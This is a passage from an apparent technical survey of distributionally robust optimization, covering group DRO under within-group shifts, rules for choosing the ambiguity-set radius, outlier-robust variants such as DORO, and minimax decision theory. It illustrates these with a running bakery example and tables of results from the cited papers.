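The benchmarks may also make these methods look better than they are. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested correction methods on small image sets where the cue almost always agreed with the class, even in the validation data. Group labels came from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. This worked poorly when the relevant features were complex or the minority groups tiny. Choosing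 settings also became unreliable because the validation data contained so few minority cases. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided this problem on Waterbirds by balancing the backgrounds within each class in the validation set, and they warned that tuning would be noisier without that.

### Changes inside a group

Jo and colleagues address the assumption that each group's cases stay the same. Their ambiguity set has two levels. The opponent chooses any mixture of the groups and may also move the cases within each group:

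$$\mathcal P=\Big\{\sum_g q_g\,Q_g:\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\ \text{for every } g\Big\}$$

$P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ in the training data, and $W_\infty$ is the type-∞ Wasserstein distance. A bound on this distance limits how far any single case may move. Jo and colleagues set $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in group $g$, so cases in small groups may move farther, but no case can change class. They measure the distance between two images using the network's internal representations just before its output layer, because the distance between raw pixels reflects little of their content.

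Training adds one step to group DRO. After drawing an example, the algorithm moves the example's representation in a direction that increases the loss, and pulls it back if it is more than $\varepsilon_g$ from where it started. The algorithm then uses the loss at the new position to update the group's weight and the model. The training objective is an upper bound on the true worst case, since some positions may not correspond to any real image.

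To test this, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. In a set of coloured digits, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore them in the test. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

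| Data set | Group DRO, no change | Two-level set, no change | Group DRO, changed group | Two-level set, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | **71.8** |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | **93.7** |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | **72.1** |

Glasses alone lowered group DRO's result on CelebA by almost 30 points, and the two-level set recovered about 12 of them. On the digits, the standard deviation of group DRO's result was 8.2 points, so the difference there may be due to chance. The Waterbirds figures are higher after the change because the original data label three species of landbird as waterbirds. With correct labels and no change, group DRO reached 94.1 percent and the two-level set reached 95.1 percent.

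The radius is harder to interpret here than in the thermometer example, where it was half a degree, because the network produces the representations and their scale can change during training. If every representation doubled and the output layer's weights halved, the predictions would stay the same, but a shift of size $\varepsilon_g$ would change the scores only half as much. Jo and colleagues choose ε with a data-driven rule, and a developer can't easily translate the resulting value into a statement about glasses or species.

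## How large should the set be, and who decides?

Jo and colleagues' radius comes from a formula and is hard to interpret in terms of glasses or seabirds. Every ambiguity set needs a radius, but the duality arguments work for any radius, so they don't help to choose one. Researchers disagree about what it should measure. Many statisticians and operations researchers treat the set as a confidence region, which should be just large enough to allow for an unlucky sample and should shrink as data accumulate. Others, often in machine learning, treat the radius as a limit on how much the distribution might change in the future, which more data from before the change don't reduce.

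### Allowing for an unlucky sample

In their 2013 paper, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues took the radius of a φ-divergence ball from a classical statistical test. Suppose there are $m$ possible values and $n$ independent observations. In large samples, $n$ times the chi-square divergence between the true and the observed probabilities behaves like the sum of $m-1$ squared standard normal variables. (The last probability follows from the others.) To contain the true distribution 95 percent of the time, the ball needs the radius

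$$\rho=\frac{\varphi''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95}$$

where $\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95}$ is the value that such a sum stays below with probability 95 percent. For the chi-square divergence, $\varphi''(1)=2$. The baker has three levels of demand and 100 mornings, so her radius is 5.99/100, or 0.060.

She doesn't need to know all three probabilities, though, because her bound depends only on the expected loss. Duchi and colleagues show that she can then set the radius using one squared standard normal variable, however many possible values there are. That variable exceeds 2.71 in 10 percent of samples, but in half of those she overestimates the loss, which is harmless because she only needs an upper bound. A radius of 2.71/100, or 0.027, therefore gives her a 95 percent bound.

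| Chi-square radius | What it allows for | 10 loaves | 20 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | **€7.50** | €9.50 |
| 0.027 | Error in the expected loss | **€10.15** | €10.47 |
| 0.060 | Error in any of the probabilities | €11.44 | **€10.94** |
| 1.38 | The office across the road | €26.39 | **€15.93** |

The choice between the two statistical rules changes what she bakes. If she only wants a valid bound on her expected loss, the smaller radius is better, and the gap between the two radii grows with the number of possible demand levels. With 100 levels and 1,000 mornings, covering every probability takes a radius of 0.123, and covering the expected loss takes 0.0027.

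The smaller set has a narrower guarantee, which covers the expected loss of a decision fixed in advance and the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve. The guarantee is exact only as the sample grows without limit. It also assumes, among other things, that a single distribution produced the data, though the observations may depend on one another if the dependence fades quickly. *The Empirical Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Sample Average Approximation* (2016) uses the same kind of set to bound how far a given decision falls short of the best one.

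Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus generalized the idea of borrowing from a test by including in the set every distribution that a chosen test would not reject. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, rejects a distribution at the 5 percent level if any of its cumulative probabilities is more than about $1.36/\sqrt n$ from the observed one. For the baker the limit is 13.6 percentage points, and she bakes 20 loaves when she uses that set. The analyst can pick a test that is sensitive to the departures she worries about, such as those in the tails. But Duchi and colleagues point out that these sets don't have exact coverage, so the stated confidence level is only a bound.

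The radii of the divergence balls shrink like $1/n$, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a statistical argument for a fixed radius. They call a decision disappointing if its true expected loss exceeds the predicted one, and they look for the least pessimistic prediction whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$. For a finite list of scenarios, this prediction is the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $r$ in the Burg entropy. With $r=0.01$, $e^{-rn}$ is 37 percent for 100 observations and 0.005 percent for 1,000. With more data, a planner who keeps the radius fixed becomes more certain of her bound, while one who shrinks it becomes less cautious. Additional observations protect neither of them against a change in the distribution. After 10,000 mornings, the baker's radius for covering all three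 probabilities is 0.0006, but covering the effect of the office across the road still takes a radius of 1.38.

### A hundred dimensions

For Wasserstein balls, the difference in radius between covering the distribution and covering what the decision needs is much larger. When each case consists of $d$ numbers, a ball that contains the true distribution needs a radius of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.25 for a million cases in 10 dimensions and 0.87 in 100 dimensions. Halving the radius in 100 dimensions requires $2^{100}$ times as many cases.

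The reason is that even a large sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a million cases are on record. The points within 0.43 of a recorded case in every coordinate form a cube with sides of 0.86, which has a volume of $0.86^{100}$, about three in ten million. A million such cubes cover at most 28 percent of the space. Most new cases therefore differ from every recorded case by more than 0.43 in at least one coordinate, and probability has to be moved at least that far to reach them.

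A better proof can't remove this difficulty, because the slow rate is essentially optimal, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes. But the tutorial adds that containing the true distribution is sufficient for the guarantee, not necessary. For each decision, the ball only needs to contain some distribution under which that decision does about as badly as it would under the true one. For example, an investor in 100 stocks faces 100 uncertain returns, but the loss on a given portfolio depends only on the portfolio's return, so the ball has to allow only for errors in that one quantity.

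Blanchet and colleagues use this freedom when they choose the smallest ball that keeps the true weights plausible. Their explanation is that the best parameter has only $d$ degrees of freedom, whereas a distribution is an infinite-dimensional object. Their radius is of order $n^{-1/2}$, or 0.001 for a million cases. For the square-root lasso with many features, the penalty they derive is proportional to

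$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2d}\right)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. At 95 percent, the numerator is 3.48 for 100 features and 4.56 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many features raise the penalty by less than a third. In tests on simulated and real data, this penalty performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation.

Most of their results hold in the limit of large samples with the number of dimensions fixed, which is little comfort to a planner with 200 cases and 100 dimensions. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, addresses this. With a radius $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, he shows that with high probability

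$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{true}}}[\ell]\ \le\ \max_{W(P,\hat P)\le\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\epsilon_n$$

for every decision at once, where $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$. The proof compares two quantities. The sample average of a loss strays from the true average by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and to how steeply the loss varies with the data. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball adds the radius multiplied by that same steepness, so a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough. The result needs conditions on the true distribution and on the variety of possible decisions, and Gao reports that its constants depend only mildly on the dimension in many applications.

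These smaller balls are tied to one loss function. An engineer who controls a robot solves many optimization problems with the same uncertain disturbances, and she would prefer a single set that is valid for all of them. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) still aim to cover the distribution, but they assume that the uncertain quantity consists of independent parts. They put a small ball around the data for each part and combine the balls into one set. If all 100 coordinates are independent, each ball is one-dimensional and its radius is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The confidence levels multiply, so each ball needs 99.95 percent confidence for the whole set to reach 95 percent. The assumption is reasonable for disturbances that affect separate robots but would be dangerous for shares, which tend to fall together.

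### What a small radius buys

A valid bound and a good decision are different goals. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied how decisions perform on new cases as the amount of robustness grows. Instead of a radius, they use a parameter δ that reduces the opponent's penalty for diverging from the data. Setting δ = 0 gives no protection, and larger values give more.

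They tested it on a breast cancer data set with 569 cases and on a portfolio of ten industry groups with only 50 months of returns. For the portfolio, δ = 3 cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42 percent and its average by 0.07 percent. For the cancer data, a logistic regression with δ = 0.2 had 33 percent less variance than the ordinary one, and its average performance was 1.1 percent better.

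They prove that this pattern holds generally when δ is small and the objective is smooth and concave. Because the average has zero slope at the best decision and the variance usually doesn't, a small move away from that decision changes the variance much more than the average. Suppose the expected loss is $x^2$ and the variance is $(5-x)^2$. Moving from $x=0$ to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected loss and takes 0.99 off the variance. Moving from $x=0$ to 1 adds 1 and takes off 9, because each further step removes less variance per unit of added loss.

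Gotoh and colleagues argue that lower variance matters even to a planner who cares only about her average loss, because a decision with widely spread results is sensitive to errors in the assumed probabilities. By the chi-square formula, a modest reweighting of a given size raises the expected loss by at most an amount proportional to the standard deviation. A 42 percent cut in variance lowers the standard deviation by 24 percent, so the investor's exposure to later changes in the probabilities falls by about a quarter, even though the method used only past data.

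Their calculations also suggest that the usual confidence levels make the set too large. For the portfolio, sets that contain the true distribution with 90, 95 and 99 percent probability correspond to δ = 55, 58 and 63. Gotoh and colleagues considered values between 2 and 5 reasonable, since beyond 5 each further cut in variance reduced average utility noticeably more. On three later periods of 50 months, up to March 1985, the portfolios based on the high-confidence sets had low variance but much lower average utility. These sets were meant to contain the whole distribution, so the result doesn't show that radii like those of Gao or of Duchi and colleagues would be too large.

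Their own procedure does not use a confidence level. The analyst draws many artificial samples from her data with replacement, solves the problem for a range of δ on each, and plots the resulting averages against the variances. She then picks a point on the curve, and another analyst could reasonably pick a different one.

### A budget for change

Some decisions have no true distribution for a confidence region to cover. Gao and Kleywegt mention events that may happen once or not at all. A planner who faces such an event, or who expects conditions to change, has to choose the radius using something other than the sample.

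One option is to ask an expert, who often doesn't need to be precise. The baker's best choice is 20 loaves at any radius between 6.7 and 45 percentage points, so an estimate of "somewhere between 15 and 40" is enough to choose the order. A planner can use Bertsimas and Sim's budget Γ in a similar way, by solving her problem for several values and comparing the plans and how much nominal objective value each gives up before she commits to one.

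She can also set a limit on the loss and let the method find the radius. Most business owners would find this easier than choosing a radius, because they can name a loss they couldn't bear. Gotoh and colleagues describe this approach, due to Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, as "satisficing". Suppose the baker can bear an average loss of €14 a morning. With 10 loaves, her worst-case loss reaches €14 when 10.8 points can move. With 20 loaves it reaches €14 at 15 points, and with 30 loaves it is above €14 even if none move. So she bakes 20, which keeps her average loss within €14 as long as no more than 15 points move.

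For a model that already exists, the same calculation is a stress test, which finds the smallest shift that raises the model's loss to the acceptable limit. Suppose a hospital uses the model with a loss of 0.1 on nine tenths of cases and 1.0 on the remaining hard cases, and will accept an average loss of at most 0.4. The average reaches 0.4 when hard cases make up a third of all cases, which is a chi-square divergence of 0.6. The developer reports this threshold without choosing a radius, and the doctors judge whether hard cases could plausibly make up a third of the total. The threshold still depends on which shifts the test allows. If the opponent may also alter the cases themselves, a much smaller change might be enough to reach the limit.

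Past shifts can help set the size where records exist. If the baker kept her notes from the year the office opened, she can calculate that the opening moved demand by a chi-square divergence of 1.38, or a Wasserstein distance of 5.5 customers. She should subtract the difference that chance alone produces, which for two batches of 100 mornings from an unchanged street is a chi-square divergence of about 0.04 on average. The next shift could also be larger than any on record, and a business with five years of notes may have seen only one or two sizable changes.

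When conditions drift steadily, the analyst can instead give older data less weight. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent papers that centre a Wasserstein ball on weighted data, one to allow for drift and the other for less accurate sources. If each morning counts 1 percent less than the one after it, even an endless record is only as informative as about 199 equally weighted mornings. A radius based on that number stops shrinking, so the statistical rule leaves a permanent margin, which depends on the 1 percent that someone has to choose.

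### Why held-out data can mislead

Gao notes that people often choose the radius by cross-validation, keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This works for sampling error, but it fails when people fear a shift in the data, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases and the method therefore picks a radius that suits that source.

If the baker compares her options on held-out mornings from her notebook, she will usually find that baking 10 loaves loses the least, and so choose a radius near zero. After the office opens, baking 10 loaves loses €24 a morning on average, whereas baking 20 would lose €14. Even without a shift, Gotoh and colleagues' procedure chose δ = 0 when they tuned the portfolio for average utility alone.

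Cross-validation can work if the held-out data contain the kind of change the developer fears, as they did when Globerson and Roweis tuned their spam filter. The developer could instead train on such data, but choosing a radius, which is a single number, takes far fewer cases than training a model. With 50 cases from a new hospital and an accuracy near 80 percent, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a radius that gives 60 percent accuracy from one that gives 80 percent, but not to fine-tune the radius.

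A developer without data from the new setting can simulate a shift by holding out an entire hospital or the most recent year. This again uses past shifts as a guide, but measures them by the model's loss instead of a distance. It prepares her for a new hospital that differs from the ones she has as much as they differ from one another.

### Several imperfect sources

A decision-maker often has a little data from the population of interest and a lot from a similar one. Şen and colleagues give the example of a small community hospital that adds records from a large academic medical centre in its network. They build a separate ambiguity set for each source and optimize for the worst case among the distributions that lie in all of the sets.

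Each radius then has its own meaning. For measurements with bounded noise, they suggest a type-∞ Wasserstein ball whose radius is the largest possible error. For data with outliers, the radius is the share of outliers, and for a shifted population, it is the size of the shift. The hospital can shrink the set around its own records as they accumulate, and keep a fixed radius around the academic centre's records to allow for the difference between the two groups of patients.

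Suppose the baker has recorded 16 mornings since the office opened, with an average of 18 customers. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 14 to 22 for the true average. A bakery down the road has years of notes showing an average of 20, and she judges that her own average differs from it by at most 3, which gives 17 to 23. Only averages from 17 to 22 fit both sources. If she used a set covering both ranges, from 14 to 23, she would also prepare for averages that fit only one source. If the other bakery's average were 30, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and one of her assumptions would probably be wrong.

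Optimizing over the intersection of several sources' sets is computationally hard. Known exact methods for Wasserstein balls consider every combination of one data point from each source, which makes ten billion combinations for five sources with 100 points each. In general, even checking whether the sets overlap is NP-hard. Şen and colleagues replace the exact problem with an upper bound that a solver can compute source by source. When they trained a classifier on noisy averages and histograms, this roughly halved the shortfall from the best possible result, compared with training on a single set. The intersection contains the true distribution only if every radius is large enough, so too much confidence in one source can exclude it.

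### What would settle it

The two readings of the radius conflict less than they seem to. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the data to the future distribution is at most the distance from the data to the distribution that produced them, plus the distance that distribution later moves. For the baker's 100 mornings, the first distance is below about 1.1 customers in 95 percent of samples. If she allows 5.5 customers for a change like the office, her radius is 6.6, and with 10,000 mornings it is 5.6. More data bring the radius closer to the 5.5 she allows for change, but never below it.

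Mathematics and simulation can settle the statistical part, and for many problems they largely have. The budget is an empirical question with much less evidence behind it. Answering it would require collecting many deployments in which the people responsible stated a radius in advance, then comparing each radius with the shift that occurred. If radii that experts called 90 percent safe covered the actual shift about nine times in ten, expert budgets would deserve some trust. If they did worse than a simple rule, such as doubling the largest past shift, planners should use the rule.

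The test would have to compare losses, because estimating the distance from samples suffers from high dimension in the same way as covering the distribution does. With 100 features, even two large samples from the same distribution look far apart. The planner's worst-case loss and the average loss she later incurred are single numbers, and a business can record both.

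## Does the bad distribution lie in the training data or in later use?

Most rules for choosing a radius allow for an unlucky sample or a later change, but assume the recorded data are correct. In Huber's model, some of the records are bad, and the statistician wants the answer that the good ones alone would have given. In DRO, the data are sound, and the decision-maker worries that conditions in use will be worse. Both methods are called "robust", but Huber's estimator limits the influence of a case that fits badly, while DRO over a set of reweightings gives such a case more weight.

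### Ten mornings and three forecasts

Suppose the baker starts taking orders for gluten-free cakes. Her notebook shows no orders on nine mornings and ten orders on one. She wants a single forecast, and her loss is the squared difference between it and the number of orders.

ERM gives the mean, which is 1. Huber's estimator with $k=1$ limits the odd morning's pull to 1, which the nine zeros balance at 1/9, or about 0.11. In DRO with a chi-square ball of radius 1, the opponent can raise the odd morning's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and the best forecast against that distribution is 0.4 × 10 = 4. At 4, the loss is 36 on the odd morning and 16 on the others, so the opponent still does best by putting as much weight as it can on the odd morning, and neither side can gain by changing its choice.

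The table shows the expected loss of each forecast in three situations that fit the notebook equally well.

| Forecast | The 10 is a slip, and nobody ever orders | Ten orders come on a tenth of mornings | Ten orders come on four tenths of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, 0.11 | **0.01** | 9.8 | 39.1 |
| Mean, 1 | 1.0 | **9.0** | 33.0 |
| DRO, 4 | 16.0 | 18.0 | **24.0** |

Huber's answer is right if the baker's assistant typed 10 instead of 0. The mean is right if the ten orders came from a walking club that will keep visiting about as often. DRO's answer is right if the club may start coming several times a week. The baker can find out which situation she is in by asking her assistant, but not by studying the ten numbers.

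### Choosing the best distribution instead of the worst

DRO minimizes the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, whereas many robust estimators minimize the smallest. They solve

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta,Z)$$

where the statistician looks for the distribution in the set $\mathcal R$ under which her estimate fits *best*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* derives this optimism from the order of events. Corruption happens before the statistician chooses, so she can try to undo it, and $\mathcal R$ holds the distributions that the data might have had beforehand. A shift in use happens after she has chosen, when she can no longer correct anything.

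Jiang and Xie's *Distributionally Favorable Optimization* shows the equivalence for least trimmed squares, a regression that fits only the $k$ cases with the smallest squared errors. Let $\mathcal R$ contain every weighting of the $N$ cases with weights that sum to one and are each at most $1/k$. For any coefficients, the lowest weighted error comes from putting $1/k$ on each of the $k$ best-fitting cases and nothing on the others, as least trimmed squares does.

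For the baker's ten mornings with $k=9$, no weight may exceed 1/9. The best case drops the unusual morning, so the forecast is 0. The worst case drops one of the zeros instead, so the forecast is 10/9 (about 1.11). The two methods use the same set of distributions, but their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the mean.

Huber's estimator also fits this pattern. Let the statistician correct any reading $x_i$ to a new value $z$ at a price of $k$ per unit of distance, and charge each reading

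$$\min_z\ \Big\{\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2+k\,|z-x_i|\Big\}$$

The minimization leaves a reading within $k$ of θ unchanged and moves a more distant one until it is $k$ away. The total for a moved reading is $k|x_i-\theta|-k^2/2$, the linear part of the Huber loss. In the example, the 10 moves to 1.11, and the mean of the corrected readings is 0.11. The dual formula for a Wasserstein ball has the same structure, except that it maximizes the loss minus the transport cost, so each point moves to where that difference is largest.

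Optimizing for the best case makes the computation harder, because the maximum of convex functions is convex but the minimum usually isn't. For example, if five readings were 0 and five were 10, and the statistician kept the five that fit best, estimates of 0 and 10 would both fit perfectly, and an algorithm could stop at either. However, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* cites a theorem that, for data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best case over a suitable set estimates the mean with an error that depends optimally on the corrupted share, the dimension and the sample size.

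Jiang and Xie also use the best case for records that are correct but extreme. A warehouse may have no affordable plan that meets demand after an extreme disruption, so no such plan satisfies a constraint that must hold in every scenario. If the planner may multiply any scenario's probability by up to $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ and takes the best case, she can ignore the worst share ε of scenarios without treating them as errors. Her constraint becomes a *chance constraint*, which may fail with probability at most ε.

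### Wrong labels and worst-case training

A model that trains on its worst cases will train disproportionately on mislabeled ones. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong and training concentrates on the worst tenth of cases, the mislabeled cases can make up a fifth of the training weight. Hu and colleagues found that reweighting individual cases often did worse than ERM.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether outliers cause this. They trained on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a data set used to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. On the original data, training for the worst share of cases (CVaR) and training over a chi-square ball both gave lower accuracy than ERM, on average and for the worst of four demographic groups. Accuracy also fluctuated during training while the loss fell steadily, so the solver wasn't the problem.

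Zhai and colleagues then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000 cases. Both robust methods performed well and were stable on the remaining data. When they flipped a random 20 percent of the remaining labels, ERM's accuracy fell slightly and the robust methods' accuracy fell a lot.

The flipping test is stronger evidence than the deletions because the researchers know which labels are wrong. Deleting the cases that a model finds hardest makes the data easier for any method that concentrates on hard cases, whether those cases were errors or unusual people with correct records.

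### Filtering before preparing for the worst

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, which they call DORO, places the worst case inside a best case. They assume Huber's contamination model, with a share ε of bad data, and minimize

$$\min_{P'}\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P')\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta,Z)\qquad\text{where}\quad P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P$$

Here $P'$ is a candidate for the clean distribution and $\tilde P$ is the remainder. In practice, the algorithm sorts each mini-batch by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies the usual dual formula to the rest.

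The earlier model has a loss of 0.1 on nine tenths of cases and 1.0 on the rest, so its average loss over the worst quarter is 0.46. With ε = 0.02, the filter removes a fifth of the hard cases and this average falls to 0.39. With ε = 0.1, it removes all of them and the average falls to 0.1. If the hard cases were patients with a rare condition, the objective would no longer include the model's failure on them.

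How much contamination hurts depends on the ambiguity set. Zhai and colleagues assume that the average fourth power of the loss is bounded on clean data. They prove that DORO's worst-case loss is then within about $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ of the best possible for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for a chi-square ball, and that no method can improve on either rate. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.03 and 0.32, ignoring constants. A chi-square ball lets the opponent put very large weights on extreme losses, so a few bad records do more damage.

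A second theorem bounds the loss on every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. The bound is three times the DORO risk or $3\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}/\alpha$, whichever is larger, where σ² bounds the average squared loss. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second expression is about 3σ, which is too loose to be of much use as a guarantee.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on COMPAS and two larger data sets, CelebA (recognizing blond hair) and CivilComments (detecting toxic comments). Training used no group labels.

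| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | **69.2** |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | **72.2** | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | **68.0** | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. Several gains on the larger data sets are within the 95 percent confidence intervals, and the chi-square version lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 83.9 to 82.2 percent. The filter also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for the chi-square ball.

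The tests favour DORO in two ways. DORO has an extra setting, ε, and is the same as DRO when ε = 0, so careful tuning should rarely leave it worse. Zhai and colleagues also chose the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They tried several ways of choosing without those labels, but found none satisfactory and left the problem open.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) replaces the worst case with a smoother aversion to uncertainty, but this criterion also tends to overemphasize outliers, so the paper adds the same kind of filter.

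### Keeping the two problems apart

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that earlier work combining outlier-robust learning with DRO confuses outliers in the training data with distribution shift in later use. As checks, they propose that a combined method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers.

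*Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO*, a method from 2023, fails the first check. It enlarges a Wasserstein ball around the corrupted data by letting the opponent also discard a share ε of the probability. The larger set contains the future distribution, as the method's proponents claim, but the opponent chooses to discard the records that fit well. Li and colleagues prove that the method becomes a variant of CVaR as the radius of the ball shrinks to zero. For the baker's ten mornings, CVaR with a tenth of the probability discarded gives 1.11, which is farther from the clean answer than the plain mean is. Li and colleagues conclude that the method suits outliers that will occur in later use. They also object that DORO's algorithm has not been proved to get near the minimum.

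Their own method uses the fact that a Wasserstein ball amounts to a penalty on the weights when the opponent may move the features but not the labels. For a linear model and a convex loss whose steepest slope is ζ, the penalty is $\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|_*$, where ρ is the radius. This penalty accounts for later shift and doesn't depend on the data, so corruption can only affect the other part of the objective, the average loss on clean cases. Each step of their algorithm averages the cases' feature vectors, each multiplied by a bounded number. They compute this average with a robust mean estimator that removes points along directions of unusually high variance.

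If an adversary can replace a share ε of the training cases, the method's worst-case loss is within a constant times $\sigma\zeta\|w^*\|\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Here $w^*$ is the optimal model, $\|w^*\|$ is its Euclidean length, and σ² bounds the variance of the clean features in any direction. Quadrupling the share of replaced cases doubles this bound. The number of features affects only how many training cases the method needs.

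The two goals combine easily here because this form of DRO is a penalty on the weights and does not single out badly fitted cases. It protects against small changes to the features, but not against a rare group becoming common. Protecting against that requires the solver to reweight the cases, which makes the two goals conflict again.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, limit the ambiguity set to distributions that keep the losses of the available decisions close to their values under the reference distribution. Their framework covers corrupted data, and they report that it performs well against existing methods in regressions with outliers.

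### A rare group or a cluster of errors

Every method needs an assumption about which cases are genuine. Suppose the baker's notebook covers a million mornings and shows ten orders on exactly a tenth of them and none on the rest. The walking club may have placed those orders, or nobody may ever have ordered and a faulty form turned a tenth of the zeros into tens. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so any procedure gives the same forecast in both. A forecast $T$ is off by $T$ if the form is faulty, and by $10-T$ on the club's mornings if the orders are real, so at least one of these errors is 5 or more.

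Robust estimators resolve this by assuming that good data have limited spread. If the tens are genuine, the standard deviation is 3, and a guarantee of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ with ε = 0.1 allows an error of about 0.95. That is nearly the whole difference between the mean with the tens (1) and the mean without them (0), so the guarantee is consistent with either keeping or deleting them.

The same problem arises for groups. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that training for the worst group is unsolvable in theory when neither the training nor the validation data include group information. If a classifier makes any mistakes, someone can define a group consisting only of those mistakes, on which the classifier has zero accuracy.

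Many methods therefore infer groups from losses, assuming that high-loss cases are neglected minorities. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this can't separate minority cases from *poisons*, which are training cases that an attacker has inserted with false labels. The poisons contradict more numerous clean cases that resemble them, so they are even harder to learn than the minority cases. Any loss threshold low enough to include the minority then includes the poisons too. A filter like DORO's, which discards the fraction ε of cases with the highest losses, could remove the poisons first here, but only if ε is close to their true share. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues got the best results by discarding 0.5 percent of cases, while the smallest group makes up only 0.8 percent of the data. A slightly larger ε could have removed most of that group.

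Label errors can also fall mainly on the minority. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test that corrupts up to 60 percent of the labels in minority groups and none elsewhere. With two classes, the 60 percent rate makes most of a group's labels wrong. A method that fits those labels learns the wrong answer for the group, but discounting them leaves few correct examples to learn from.

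Outside information can help distinguish mislabelled cases from correctly labelled minority cases. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of carefully checked cases with group labels to weight each remaining case. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40 percent of the class labels in the reweighted data were wrong, and most of the correctly labelled minority cases received more weight than cases from other groups. The paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set.

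A planner can do something similar by hand. If the baker checks 20 randomly chosen ten-order mornings and finds a real customer behind every one, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of such entries are errors. She can then treat the club as a group to prepare for.

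## Is the worst case the right thing to minimize?

The baker now believes that the walking club is real, but she doesn't know whether it comes on a tenth of mornings or on half of them. So far she has judged each decision by its expected loss under the worst distribution in her set, however unlikely she thinks that distribution is. Many statisticians and economists reject this rule. Some would have her weight the distributions and minimize the average loss, and others would keep the set but minimize something else.

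### Two urns

Abraham Wald made the minimax rule part of a general theory of statistics. In his 1950 book, every test or estimate is a decision with a loss, and the statistician doesn't know which distribution produced her data. If she had a *prior*, meaning a probability for each possible distribution, she could minimize her average loss. Wald called minimax "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when there is no prior or she doesn't know it.

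Leonard Savage's 1954 theory did not allow that exception. He listed seven conditions on choices between uncertain options and proved that anyone who meets them acts as though she had a probability for every event and maximized her *expected utility*, the average of a number that measures how much she values each outcome.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no probabilities can explain. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is black or red. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person wins $100 if she draws the colour she bet on. Many people prefer urn A whichever colour they bet on. If probabilities explained this preference, these people would have to think that black and red are each less than 50 percent likely in B, which is impossible because the two probabilities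 must add up to 100 percent.

Worst-case reasoning explains the preference for urn A, which gives a 50 percent chance of winning a bet on either colour. For a bet on black, the worst case is that urn B has no black balls, and for a bet on red, it is that urn B has no red ones.

### The coin as a hedge

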